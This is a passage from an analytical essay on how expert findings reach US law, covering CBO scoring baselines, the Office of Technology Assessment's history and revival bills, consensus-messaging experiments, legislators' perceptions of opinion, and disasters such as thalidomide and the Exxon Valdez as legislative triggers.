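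| Baseline | Assumption about the 2017 tax cuts | Effect of the Senate bill on deficits, 2025–2034 |
|---|---|---|
| Current law | They expire after 2025 | About $3.3 trillion higher |
| Current policy | They continue | About $0.5 trillion lower |

The bill's text is the same in both rows, so the $3.8 trillion difference comes from the baseline assumption. Under the first baseline, the bill would have broken the limit in the budget resolution, and making the tax cuts permanent would have raised deficits after 2034, which the Byrd rule forbids. Overcoming either objection would have required 60 votes, and Republicans had 53 seats. The Budget Committee chair, Lindsey Graham, claimed authority under the Budget Act to choose the baseline, and the Senate backed him 53 to 47.

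Supporters of the change pointed out, correctly, that CBO's baseline already includes the renewal of some large spending programmes when they expire, so it treats spending more generously than tax cuts. A baseline that treated both alike would be reasonable. But in 2017 the same party had counted the tax cuts as ending in 2025 so that they would fit under its limit. In 2025 it counted their extension as free, so it never counted the cost of the later years.

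The Senate passed the bill 51 to 50 with the vice president's vote, and the House passed it 218 to 214. CBO later estimated that the law would add $3.4 trillion to deficits and leave 10 million more people uninsured in 2034. Legislators had seen projections of higher deficits and coverage losses before they voted, but they could ignore them because a majority had removed the rule that would have given them force.

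Congress has overridden scores more quietly, too. A 2010 law orders automatic spending cuts when tax and spending laws add to deficits. In December 2017, Congress exempted the new tax law from this requirement in a separate stopgap spending bill. A score has procedural force only while a majority is willing to keep applying its own rules. Changing them takes some effort and attracts criticism, so leaders usually redesign a bill instead.

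### What the Office of Technology Assessment did

OTA's board had twelve voting members, three from each party in each chamber, and its chair alternated between the House and the Senate. The board set the office's policies and appointed the director, who sat on it without a vote. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a committee chair could request a study, either alone or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. The board could also request one, as could the director in consultation with the board. An ordinary member had no right to request one.

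A full assessment could take 18 months or more. OTA's staff worked with outside contractors and expert panels, took in the views of organised interest groups, and sent drafts out for peer review. The office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, and had a cap of 143 employees for most of its last decade. It set out options and their likely consequences without recommending one, much like Pielke's honest broker.

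In 1980, Congress considered making manufacturers put chemical markers in explosives so that police could trace bombs. Manufacturers said the markers were costly and ineffective. According to The New Republic's *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad*, OTA found that the markers could help the police, but that there were real doubts about their safety and cost. Congress did not impose the requirement. This was the result the manufacturers wanted, but OTA's work let members reach it without relying on the manufacturers' claims.

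The clearest case of OTA influencing a law concerned polygraphs. In 1983 the Reagan administration wanted to use them more widely to find the source of leaks. OTA concluded that the machines register signs of stress but cannot reliably tell whether lying caused it. Congress temporarily halted the expansion, and a few years later it drew on the same findings when it restricted private employers' use of polygraphs. In this case experts had answered a narrow factual question that bore directly on the decision. The New Republic's piece is an argument for reviving OTA, so its examples are presumably among the best. Senator Jim Sasser told a hearing in 1979 that, according to his colleagues, most OTA studies ended up gathering dust in a warehouse.

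No rule of either chamber referred to OTA's findings. If a committee ignored OTA's report on polygraphs, nobody could raise a point of order and the bill needed no extra votes, whereas a bill may need 60 votes if its committee ignores a CBO estimate. OTA's findings were also harder to attach to a rule, because a parliamentarian can't compare "useful to the police, but with doubts about safety" with a numerical limit.

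### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won both chambers in November 1994, after forty years in the minority in the House, and promised to shrink Congress's own budget. OTA's budget was about $22 million a year. The House did not appoint its members of OTA's board in the new Congress. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee on the legislative branch, argued that the office duplicated work by the Congressional Research Service, the General Accounting Office and the National Academies, though he called its staff "good, solid professionals".

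Some Republicans defended OTA. One of them, Amo Houghton, proposed cutting its budget to $15 million and moving it into the Congressional Research Service. The House approved a transfer, but the Senate Appropriations Committee objected that the two bodies worked so differently that a merger would harm the research service. The final law closed OTA.

Critics had other complaints, which may explain why so few members fought for OTA. The most common was that its reports arrived after Congress had decided. Others thought OTA was biased and pointed mainly to its work on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. In a 1984 OTA study, the physicist Ashton Carter doubted that the shield could work. The Heritage Foundation accused some of OTA's staff of trying to discredit the plan, though in the same paper it praised the office's quality controls.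 Senator Jesse Helms called the work "pernicious and distorted". Rush Holt, a physicist and former congressman, replied years later that OTA had simply concluded that the technology would not work as claimed. Democrats had controlled the House for nearly all of OTA's existence, so Republicans had some reason to suspect the choice of topics even if they accepted the analysis.

The political scientist Bruce Bimber gave a different account in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), arguing that OTA became more neutral over time because it answered to committees and members from both parties and had to avoid offending any of them. If he is right, neutrality helped OTA survive under ordinary conditions but left it without a group in Congress that depended on it. In a 1990 survey, half of congressional staff called OTA "very" useful and none called it useless, but Congress still abolished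 it.

The Congressional Research Service survived 1995 even though its reports, like OTA's, had no procedural force, so that lack alone does not explain why OTA closed. CRS answers questions from every member, while OTA mostly served committee chairs. An advisory office may need either a formal role in congressional procedure or a large number of users to survive.

### Attempts to replace it

Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created OTA, so it could reopen the office by funding it and appointing a board. Instead it turned to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), formerly the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes. GAO published its first technology assessment, on biometric border checks, in 2002 and had published 16 by early 2020. In 2019 it set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team, which grew from 49 people to 116 by 2021. By March 2025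 the team had published 32 assessments, and in 2024 it advised Congress more than 90 times, according to GAO.

At Congress's request, a panel of the National Academy of Public Administration recommended in 2019 that GAO and the Congressional Research Service both do more, and that Congress create an office to help members use the agencies' work. Representative Mark Takano of California noted in testimony to a House subcommittee that Congress had followed only the first part (Takano 2024). The panel did not evaluate reviving OTA, because Congress had declined for so long to revive it.

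GAO's science team could lose staff because of a dispute over auditing that has nothing to do with science. GAO has accused the Trump administration of breaking budget laws, and Heller (2026), in *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*, reported that the House Appropriations Committee had advanced a 25 percent cut to GAO's budget in May. In November, Senate Republicans proposed an increase of nearly 6 percent, which would still leave GAO with about 450 fewer positions than in late 2024. GAO has had no permanent head since its last one retired in 2025. A draft bill in the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would write the science team into law and authorise $13.4 million a year for it, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

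Members have also tried to bring back OTA. The House voted for $6 million in 2019, but the final spending law left it out. Takano introduced revival bills in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and none advanced. On 29 October 2026 he and four colleagues, including the Republican Jay Obernolte, introduced another, which would rename OTA the Congressional Office of Technology. As MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office* describes it, the bill responds to most of the old complaints. Any member could ask for technical help and would get an answer within 14 days. The board would still approve major assessments but would have to balance them between the parties as far as practicable. The director would report each year how many requests came from each party, and the board would publish the report.

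The office would still only inform members, who could receive an answer within 14 days and disregard it without affecting a bill's progress. The bill to revive the office had only about two months to pass when its sponsors introduced it, and FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* notes that it specifies no funding. The most recent funding request was for $6 million, less than a fifth of OTA's 1995 budget adjusted for inflation.

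## From expert consensus through public opinion to votes

A member of Congress can ignore an advisory office with little consequence, but she needs her constituents' votes to keep her seat. Many people who publicise expert consensus therefore aim at voters and expect legislators to follow. In the model of one vote, they are trying to raise V, the pressure from voters, rather than the legislator's own p.

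Expert consensus has to pass through five steps to change votes by way of public opinion. Voters have to hear about the consensus, change their beliefs because of it, and come to support a policy because their beliefs changed. Legislators then have to notice the change in their voters and vote differently. If half of the effect is lost at each step, about 3 percent remains at the end.

### What a consensus message does to voters

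Most of the experiments concern climate change, because climate scientists agree almost completely on its cause and the public underestimates this agreement. At least 97 percent of climate scientists have concluded that humans are warming the planet. *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015) cites a 2014 survey in which only 12 percent of Americans put the figure at 90 percent or higher.

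In the gateway belief model, a change in perceived expert consensus leads to changes in other beliefs. A voter who learns that nearly all climate scientists agree becomes more confident that the climate is changing and that people are the cause, and she worries more. Those changes then make her more supportive of action. The model predicts no other effect of the message on her support.

To test it, van der Linden and colleagues surveyed 1,104 Americans about climate change twice. Between the two rounds, most of them saw the 97 percent figure as a sentence, a pie chart, a metaphor or in some other form, while a control group read unrelated news. The message raised people's estimate of the consensus by 12.8 points out of 100. The published coefficients let us trace that increase through the rest of the model.

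| Step | Calculation | Change on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus | measured | 12.8 |
| Belief that the climate is changing | 12.8 × 0.12 | 1.5 |
| Belief that humans cause it | 12.8 × 0.15 | 1.9 |
| Worry | 12.8 × 0.07 + 1.5 × 0.07 + 1.9 × 0.13 | 1.3 |
| Support for public action | 1.5 × 0.08 + 1.9 × 0.08 + 1.3 × 0.19 | 0.5 |

So a rise of nearly 13 points in perceived consensus becomes a rise of half a point in support.

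Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studied how cultural loyalties affect people's views of science, argued that the experiment had not shown even that. In *The "Gateway Belief" illusion*, Kahan (2017) compared the two groups' answers after the message, which the original article had not reported. Support for action differed by 2.5 points, belief in climate change by 1.3 and worry by 2.5, and none of these differences was statistically significant. He also objected that the model linked the message only to perceived consensus, and that the remaining coefficients were correlations, which could arise if people who revised one answer upwards tended to revise the others too.

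Van der Linden's team replied that the message can affect support through the intermediate beliefs even when its overall effect on support is too small to detect. They also argued that Kahan should have compared how much each person changed between the two rounds, which removes a lot of noise. By that measure, 40 percent of people who saw the message raised their support by more than the median change, compared with 21 percent of the control group. They reported that a larger national replication had found clear effects on every outcome.

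Kahan was right that the published averages mixed the two groups, and that a reader could easily mistake them for the effect of the message. But his own test had too few people in the control group to reliably detect an effect of the predicted size. The researchers had split the sample into eleven groups, which left about 100 people in the only control group. His figures imply that comparing final answers could pick up only differences of about six points or more, twelve times the half point that the model predicts.

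Larger studies agree on the general pattern. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg and colleagues, 2022) combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. Hearing about the consensus once raised perceived consensus by 0.55 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) and belief in the scientific facts by 0.12.

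*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) also measured support for policy. About 7,000 people saw either the 97 percent message or a control message. The last column of the table converts the results to a more familiar quantity, assuming that answers follow a bell curve.

| Outcome | Effect in standard deviations | Chance that a random person who saw the message scores higher than one who did not |
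|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus | 0.47 | 63% |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 | 53% |
| Belief that the climate is changing | 0.06 | 52% |
| Worry | 0.05 | 51% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

With no effect, the chance would be 50 percent. The interval for support runs from −0.03 to 0.08, so the true effect may be zero. The estimate is also very close to what the gateway model predicted. Judging from Kahan's figures, support in the 2015 experiment had a standard deviation of roughly 22 points, so half a point is about 0.02 standard deviations. An effect this small would hardly move a legislator even if it is real, so the dispute between Kahan and van der Linden's team matters less for legislation than its tone suggests.

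The 27-country figures may understate the effect on the general public. The researchers recruited through social media, and 68 percent of the participants had a university degree. Participants already put the consensus at 85 percent on average before they saw the message, so they had little left to learn. Some American experiments have found larger effects on support.

The experiments also make the effect look larger than it would be in ordinary life, because every participant read the message and nobody contradicted it. Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledged that this could overstate the effect, since people ordinarily meet conflicting claims. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* reviews research which found that material from sceptical organisations, news that gives sceptics disproportionate space and a single conspiracy video can each lower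 perceived consensus. Effects on belief may also fade. Kahan cites an experiment by Deryugina and Shurchkov in which a consensus message made people more confident that humans cause climate change, but six months later their answers no longer differed significantly from their original ones.

Backlash seems to be a smaller problem. *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives* (Rode, Dent and Ditto, 2022) combined 20 experiments with 19,200 participants. The researchers thought some conservatives might resent being told what scientists agree on, but found no evidence that the messages backfired. In the 27 countries, right-leaning people corrected their estimates of the consensus slightly more than others, probably because they started further from the truth.

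Changes in beliefs have little effect on support for policy, partly because the message concerns only the cause of warming. A voter who accepts it can still think that a carbon tax would be useless or would cost her too much. Researchers in the 27-country study tried a second message, which added that 88 percent of surveyed climate scientists regard climate change as a crisis, but it did no better than the first. The questions about support were also vague. In the 2015 experiment, participants said whether "people should be doing more or less to reduce climate change", and half of them already scored 81 or higher out of 100 before any message, which left little room for an increase. A bill that imposes costs has more opponents to persuade, but a finding about causes gives them less reason to change their minds.

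State and local officials moved further in Lee's experiment, perhaps because his sentences dealt directly with what each policy would do.

### Party leaders as messengers

Voters hear about experts mostly through the news, where politicians also appear. *Party Cues in the News* (2021), by Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula, examines several decades of American news about climate change. As scientists became more certain, politicians appeared more often in the coverage, and Democrats sent a clearer message than Republicans did. Merkley and Stecula found that Republican voters grew more sceptical in response to the Democratic messages. They argue that learning the other party's position from the news influenced these voters more than the scientists' agreement did.

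The timing of news and polls is weak evidence of causation on its own, because the two parties were also moving apart on many other issues. Experiments with letters support the idea that politicians can lead opinion. In Broockman and Butler's *How Do Citizens React When Politicians Support Policies They Oppose?*, state legislators sent letters to constituents who disagreed with them on an issue. Some letters argued for the legislator's position in detail and others barely explained it. Constituents moved towards the legislator's view, often even when the letter offered little justification, and they did not think less of the legislator for disagreeing with them.

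No one in that experiment received a letter from a scientist, so it cannot show which messenger is stronger. But it does mean that voters and legislators influence each other's opinions. If a senator's vote matches opinion in her state, she may have followed her voters or they may have followed her, and a correlation between polls and roll calls cannot distinguish the two. The experiment also suggests that an expert consensus that persuades party leaders may later shift public opinion without any campaign aimed at the public.

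### Do legislators notice?

Legislators often misjudge what their voters want. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, asked 3,765 state legislative politicians to estimate support in their districts for nine policies. Politicians in both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were, and Republicans were responsible for much of the error. Broockman and Skovron think this is partly because Republican citizens had been especially likely to contact legislators, particularly Republican ones, which would have made districts seem more conservative than they were. With errors of that size, few legislators would notice opinion moving by a point or two.

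Legislators sometimes vote differently when they learn what their constituents think. In 2008 New Mexico's governor called a special summer session to consider his spending proposals. Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, surveyed 10,690 residents about the proposals and sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. These legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents. Butler and Nickerson concluded that legislators want to be more responsive than they normally are, and can be when they have good information about their constituents' opinions.

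The experiment was small, because New Mexico's legislature has only 112 members. In 2014 Alexander Coppock reanalysed it on the theory that legislators who received the results had told ideologically similar colleagues. He estimated a total effect nearly twice as large as the original, a figure other researchers may still repeat. *Information Spillovers* (Coppock 2017) withdrew that estimate after others found that his code had mistakenly treated every legislator as equally close to every other. The corrected estimate for receiving the results directly was a fall of 25 percentage points in support for the bill, with an interval from a fall of 62.5 points to a rise of 17.5. He concluded that the experiment was too small to detect information spreading between legislators. The correction does not refute the original comparison, but a few dozen votes are weak evidence.

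Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter got a much less encouraging result with many more legislators. In two field experiments, reported in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (2021), they invited 2,346 legislators to look at an online dashboard that estimated opinion in each legislator's district from a large national survey. Despite repeated efforts to reach them, only 11 percent opened it. Those who did were no better afterwards at judging what their constituents thought.

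Several differences between the experiments could explain this, and timing is probably the most important. The New Mexico results concerned proposals that legislators were about to vote on, so they could use the information that week. Kalla and Porter offered general information on well-known national issues, on which most legislators already had a position and a party line. Using a dashboard also takes more effort than reading a sheet of results for one's own district. Zelizer avoided that problem by briefing members in person.

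The two teams also measured different things. Butler and Nickerson looked at votes, while Kalla and Porter asked legislators to estimate public opinion. A legislator could glance at a poll, vote accordingly and forget the number before a researcher asked for it. Chance may also explain some of the difference in results, since large effects found in small experiments often shrink in replications. Kalla and Porter's larger study is better evidence about what happens when outsiders send legislators unsolicited polling data. Butler and Nickerson's smaller study suggests that such data can matter when the issue is new and a vote is close at hand.

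A legislator could not have seen the effect of a consensus message in polls like those in New Mexico. If respondents were evenly spread, the survey covered about 150 people in each state House district, which gives a margin of error of around eight points. That is accurate enough to distinguish an evenly split district from one that is 70 percent in favour, but not to detect a shift of one point.

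### Multiplying the links

To combine the estimates in one calculation, suppose that a bill divides voters evenly and a campaign publicises an expert consensus on the problem the bill addresses. In the 27-country study, support rose by 0.02 standard deviations among people who saw the message. On a bell curve, that moves about 0.8 percent of people from opposing the bill to supporting it. The upper end of the interval, 0.08, would move 3.2 percent. No one has measured the other three quantities in the calculation for a real campaign, so the figures for them are guesses. One set is moderate and the other is as favourable as is reasonable.

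| Link | Moderate | Favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Share of voters who take in the message | 30% | 100% |
| Rise in support among them | 0.8 points | 3.2 points |
| Share of that rise that legislators notice | 50% | 100% |
| Rise in the chance of a yes vote for each point they notice | 0.5 points | 1 point |
| **Rise in each legislator's chance of voting yes** | **0.06 points** | **3.2 points** |
| **Extra yes votes in a House of 435** | **about a quarter of a vote** | **about 14** |

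The moderate column is not especially pessimistic. It assumes that 30 percent of voters take in the message, but after years of publicity about climate science, only 12 percent of Americans had a roughly correct idea of the consensus in 2014. Because the estimates for each link are multiplied together, improving one of them does not help much. If the campaign reached every voter and the other moderate guesses stayed the same, it would gain a little less than one vote.

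Fourteen votes would decide many bills, but a campaign would gain that many only if every voter heard the message without a rebuttal, every legislator followed opinion at the same rate, and the effect were at the top of its plausible range. Members whose party leaders oppose the bill would be unlikely to follow opinion at that rate, as would members in safe seats.

The calculation treats the message as a single event. Over twenty years, agreement among scientists can change what schools teach, what journalists treat as settled and which new voters enter the electorate, and a fifteen-minute experiment doesn't measure those changes. A message could also matter more for a new issue than for climate change, since fewer people would have taken sides. These are reasons to think the long-run effect is larger than a quarter of a vote, but they don't show how much larger, and an effect that takes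 years would not help pass a bill this session.

### Majority support and salience

Even when most voters want a policy, they may not get it. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips (2012) estimated public support in every American state for 39 policies, on subjects including abortion, health care and education. States were more likely to have a policy where more people wanted it, but policy matched the majority's view only about half the time.

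Those two findings are compatible. Suppose states pass a certain kind of law once support reaches 65 percent. A state with 70 percent support will have the law and one with 40 percent will not, so opinion matters a great deal. But states with support between 50 and 65 percent will lack the law even though a majority wants it. A consensus message that raises support from 55 to 56 percent in one of those states will not get the law passed.

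Lax and Phillips found that salience was one of the strongest influences on whether policy matched opinion. Legislators have reason to care how many people support a bill, but more reason to care how many would vote against them over it. Suppose that 70 of every 100 voters in a district favour a limit on a solvent in drinking water and 30 oppose it. Only 2 percent of the supporters would switch their vote to punish a legislator who opposed the limit, but a quarter of the opponents, many of whom work at the plant that uses the solvent, would switch if she supported it. She would lose 7.5 votes in every 100 by supporting the limit and 1.4 by opposing it, so she would do better to side with the minority.

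A survey question about support can show that 70 percent of people favor a policy and 30 percent oppose it, but not how many would switch their vote over it. The closest measure of salience in the consensus experiments is worry, which rose by 0.05 standard deviations across the 27 countries, but people can worry about an issue without voting on it.

Phone calls from constituents are a better signal that people care, because calling takes some effort. In *Call Your Legislator*, Bergan and Cole (2015) tested the effect of such calls on a 2011 bill that would require every school district in Michigan to have an anti-bullying policy. Callers working for a health charity phoned voters, told them about a student who had killed himself after an assault by older pupils, and offered to connect them to their legislator's office to ask for a yes vote. The researchers randomly assigned each legislator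 a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls, or no calls.

Being targeted with calls raised a legislator's chance of supporting the bill by about 12 percentage points, hundreds of times the moderate estimate for a consensus message. This took a few dozen calls per legislator. A conservative Christian group opposed the bill, and some Republicans saw it as a way to promote gay rights. But there was little other campaigning on either side, so the calls may have stood out more than they would have on a national issue, where an office might receive thousands.

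Bergan and Cole say that such calls do not represent what a district thinks. The charity's callers connected only people who agreed to ask for a yes vote, and the script included no expert findings. A scientific society could organise similar calls, and a consensus might help it recruit people to make them. The company that uses the solvent could also hire a phone bank, and a legislator's office that received thirty calls could not easily tell whether toxicologists agreed with the callers.

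## Disasters as triggers of legislation

The callers in Michigan began by telling voters about one student's death. News of a disaster reaches far more people than a phone bank can. Congress has sometimes neglected a bill for years, then passed it within months of a disaster. Several theories of policymaking treat such events as the main reason a law passes when it does. In these theories, experts' role is to have a proposal ready.

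### Streams, monopolies and focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon set out the best-known of these theories in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described three largely independent streams. In the problem stream, an accident or a worrying statistic leads people to think the government should act. In the policy stream, specialists draft and criticise proposals, sometimes for years. In the politics stream, elections, pressure groups and the public mood change what leaders will accept. A proposal can reach the agenda during a policy window, a short period when somebody can join the three streams. Kingdon called the people who join them policy entrepreneurs.

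Suppose toxicologists recommended a limit on a solvent five years ago and nobody in Congress took it up. Then a town finds the solvent in its wells, and the new committee chair happens to represent that town. An aide who remembers the recommendation can now get it a hearing, but only while the chair holds her seat.

A hearing does not guarantee a law. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé 2026) reviews later work that splits Kingdon's policy window in two. In the agenda window, a problem and a proposal come together. In the decision window, party seat counts and vetoes determine whether the proposal passes. A disaster can open the agenda window without opening the decision window.

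In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones tried to explain why most policies barely change for decades and then change a great deal at once. They attributed the stability to policy monopolies, small groups that control both how people understand an issue and which institutions decide it. Sudden change, or punctuation, comes when outsiders break that control, which does not require a disaster. In their best-known case, American nuclear power, press coverage had turned hostile before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and Congress had already abolished the committee that oversaw the industry and was friendly to it. Scientists who dissented over reactor safety helped end that monopoly, so expert disagreement can also help bring about change.

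In *After Disaster*, Thomas Birkland defines focusing events as sudden calamities that make citizens and policymakers pay more attention to a problem. The Antarctic ozone hole fits that definition badly because it was a slow change that researchers discovered. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), Birkland found that most such events change which issues dominate a policy field, but that the effect depends on who is already organised in that field.

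Birkland's comparison of earthquakes and hurricanes bears on the influence of experts. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's summary, earthquake policy focused mainly on reducing future damage, while hurricane policy focused on relief for victims. Birkland attributed the difference to a broad and cohesive earthquake coalition that hurricanes lacked. However, the comparison covers only two hazards, and policy may partly have shaped the coalition. In 1977 Congress created a federal earthquake research programme, which pays some of the experts who then testify about reducing damage.

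### Thalidomide and the drug law of 1962

American drug law had already changed once because of a disaster. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical relative of antifreeze, and the medicine killed more than a hundred people. The company had tested the product for taste and colour, but the FDA historian John Swann says in FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* that a basic search of the literature would have revealed the danger. Bills that had stalled in Congress then became the 1938 law, which made companies show that a drug was safe before selling it.

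Drug makers still did not have to show that their drugs worked. Senator Estes Kefauver, a Tennessee Democrat, began hearings in 1959 because he thought drug prices were too high, and a former company executive surprised the committee by saying that some products were useless. Kefauver's 1961 bill would have required proof of effectiveness, tightened control of drug trials and changed patent rules to lower prices. The industry opposed it, as did the American Medical Association and many medical researchers, partly because of the controls on trials. The White House withheld its support.

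The 1962 Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which required proof that drugs were effective, passed after the thalidomide disaster without an expert consensus behind that requirement. Some specialists had argued for it, but the American Medical Association opposed it. People often describe the law as an expert proposal that a disaster pushed through, but experts had not agreed on the proposal.

Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors in more than 40 countries had prescribed, including to pregnant women with morning sickness. In late 1961 a German paediatrician and an Australian doctor independently linked it to missing or stunted limbs in newborns. The manufacturer withdrew its application for American approval the following March. That spring Helen Taussig, a cardiologist at Johns Hopkins, told Congress what she had seen in Europe, but few newspapers covered her testimony. In July, with their bill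 struggling, Kefauver and his staff gave the Washington Post the story of Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who had refused to approve the drug because the evidence of its safety was poor.

The Washington Post ran the thalidomide story on its front page on 15 July 1962. On 3 August President Kennedy sent the Senate Judiciary Committee amendments to Kefauver's drug bill that he called "essential to strengthen" it. The House approved the final text by 347 to 0 on 4 October, and Kennedy signed it on 10 October, 87 days after the article. TIME's *Medicine* (1962) credited the law's passage to the thalidomide shock rather than to Kefauver's three-year investigation.

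Specialists had known for about eight months that thalidomide caused birth defects before Congress moved in July 1962, and one of them had told members in person. The publicity that July was new, and Senator Kefauver, whose bill had stalled, had arranged it. He was a policy entrepreneur in Kingdon's sense.

The Kefauver-Harris Amendments addressed the thalidomide disaster less directly than one would expect. Frances Kelsey of the FDA had kept the drug off the American market under the 1938 safety rules, yet the most important new provision concerned effectiveness. The controls on trials were more directly relevant, because the company had given thalidomide to about 1,200 American doctors for testing, and 17 affected babies were born in the United States. FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* explains that the agency drafted some provisions specifically to prevent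 another thalidomide. *Orphans in the Market* recounts that most of the measures on price, which had been Kefauver's original purpose, disappeared. The disaster had given hesitant senators no reason to support them.

Laws passed in response to disasters have critics. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* (2026) calls the 1962 amendments "crisis-driven regulatory panic" and points out that thalidomide does not cause birth defects in pregnant rats and mice, the animals that laboratories use most. This is a fair objection to relying on animal tests, but a weaker one to the amendments' effectiveness rule, which required well-controlled studies in people.

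### The Exxon Valdez and fourteen years of oil spill bills

The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 is the better example of expert work that came before the disaster. In 1974 Congress directed the Attorney General to study how to compensate victims of oil spills. The study, delivered in July 1975, included a draft bill for a single national system that would make spillers pay up to a limit and cover the rest from a fund.

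Walter Jones, who chaired the House Merchant Marine and Fisheries Committee, wrote an exasperated history of what happened next, *Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation* (1989). By his account, his committee approved a bill in every Congress, and the full House passed a bill in five of those Congresses. The main obstacle was pre-emption, or whether the federal law should override state laws, some of which were stricter. The House generally wanted to override them at least partly, and the Senate did not. President Reagan's administration also opposed the bill until 1984.

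Large spills kept happening, and most did not produce the law.

| Spill | Gallons | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| Santa Barbara, California, 1969 | about 0.7 million | Passed a 1970 law making spillers liable for cleanup |
| Argo Merchant, off Massachusetts, 1976 | 8.5 million | House passed the bill 322 to 59; no general law |
| Amoco Cadiz, France, 1978 | 68 million | Passed a narrower law on offshore drilling |
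| Ixtoc I, Mexico, 1979 | 125 to 140 million | House passed the bill 288 to 11; dropped in conference |
| Exxon Valdez, Alaska, 1989 | 11 million | Passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 |

The size of the spills doesn't explain the pattern. On television, Americans saw oil from the Santa Barbara and Alaska spills on their own beaches, but some of the Ixtoc oil reached Texas too. In 1980 members of Congress were also worried about Love Canal, a New York neighbourhood built over buried chemical waste. They put the oil provisions into the hazardous waste bill, then removed them to get it passed.

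Jones and his allies introduced the latest version of their bill on 16 March 1989, eight days before the tanker ran aground. Political conditions had already improved before the spill. Reagan had left office, and George Mitchell, who had sponsored a 1986 Senate bill that left state laws alone, had become majority leader. Within three months of the spill, Jones's committee approved a bill with a fund that would pay up to $1 billion per spill, five times the whole fund it had proposed in 1976. House leaders then agreed to combine the compensation plan with measures to prevent spills.

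The House passed its version by 375 to 5 that November, but the two chambers argued over the final text until the next summer. In June, while another tanker was leaking oil off Galveston, The Texas Observer (1990) reported that disputes over pre-emption and a double-hull requirement for tankers were holding up the bill. The Senate approved the agreed text by 99 to 0 and the House by 360 to 0. President George H. W. Bush signed it almost 17 months after the Exxon Valdez spill.

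The earlier work supplied the structure of the law, but the spill changed much of the content. Oil & Gas Journal's *Conferees Agree on Oil Spill Liability Measure for U.S* (1990) reported that negotiators raised shipowners' liability from $150 to $1,200 a ton. For a ship of about 95,000 gross tons, roughly the size of the Exxon Valdez, the limit would rise from $14 million to $114 million. Exxon had spent more than $200 million on the cleanup by mid-1989. The law also required double hulls, whose value the industry had disputed for years.

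The final act left state laws in place, although the 1975 study had recommended one uniform law that would pre-empt them and Jones's committee had voted 26 to 16 for pre-emption even after the spill. Expert work had been available for fourteen years, and legislators still rejected the part they had fought over the most.

The unanimous final votes are weak evidence of what moved legislators, because once a spill had made opposition embarrassing, opponents did better to bargain over the text and then vote yes.

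### Mass shootings and state gun laws

Case studies cannot show what would have happened without the disaster. Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin tried to estimate that in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (2020), using more than 20,000 gun bills introduced by state legislators between 1989 and 2014. They compared the change in gun legislation in states that had just had a mass shooting with the change in other states over the same period. Which state has a shooting in which year is close to random, so this comparison is much better evidence of causation than a before-and-after account.

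A mass shooting increased the number of gun bills in the state by about 15 percent over the following year. Per death, the effect was roughly 66 times that of other gun homicides, which suggests that salience depends heavily on how people die.

The laws that passed after a shooting depended on which party controlled the legislature. Under Republicans, the number of laws loosening gun restrictions roughly doubled in the following year, though an earlier version of the paper put the rise at 75 percent. Under Democrats, there was no significant change in the number of laws loosening or tightening restrictions, but an effect could have gone undetected because few gun laws pass in any one state and year.

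Poliquin has given later examples of states loosening and tightening gun laws after mass shootings. Texas dropped its licence and training requirements for carrying a handgun in 2021, two years after a gunman attacked a Walmart in El Paso. California passed several new restrictions after the 2015 shooting in San Bernardino. A legislator who thinks armed citizens stop killers and one who thinks fewer guns would mean fewer killings can both see the same shooting as a reason to act.

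A National Research Council panel concluded in 2004 that the available studies did not show whether laws allowing people to carry guns raised or lowered crime, so the laws that loosened gun restrictions did not come from expert agreement. Their sponsors only needed to have a text ready. Poliquin told UCLA Anderson Review that supporters of gun control are now better prepared too, with informed advocates and specific policies whenever shootings are in the news.

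Congress has responded to shootings less predictably. After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, a Senate proposal to expand background checks got 54 of the 60 votes it needed. In 2022 Congress passed a modest gun law a month after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas. The Sandy Hook vote is hard to explain if any sufficiently horrifying event opens a window for legislation.

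### Does the combined claim hold?

Many people who study these cases combine the two explanations, arguing that events determine when a law passes and earlier expert agreement provides its text. The model of one vote shows why this is plausible. In it, the legislator whose party is hostile (P = −4) values a solution at 10 and needs a total above 8 to vote yes. A disaster might raise voter pressure, V, from 1 to 4.

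| | No disaster (V = 1) | Disaster (V = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts divided (p = 0.5) | 2 (votes no) | 5 (votes no) |
| Experts agree (p = 0.9) | 6 (votes no) | 9 (votes yes) |

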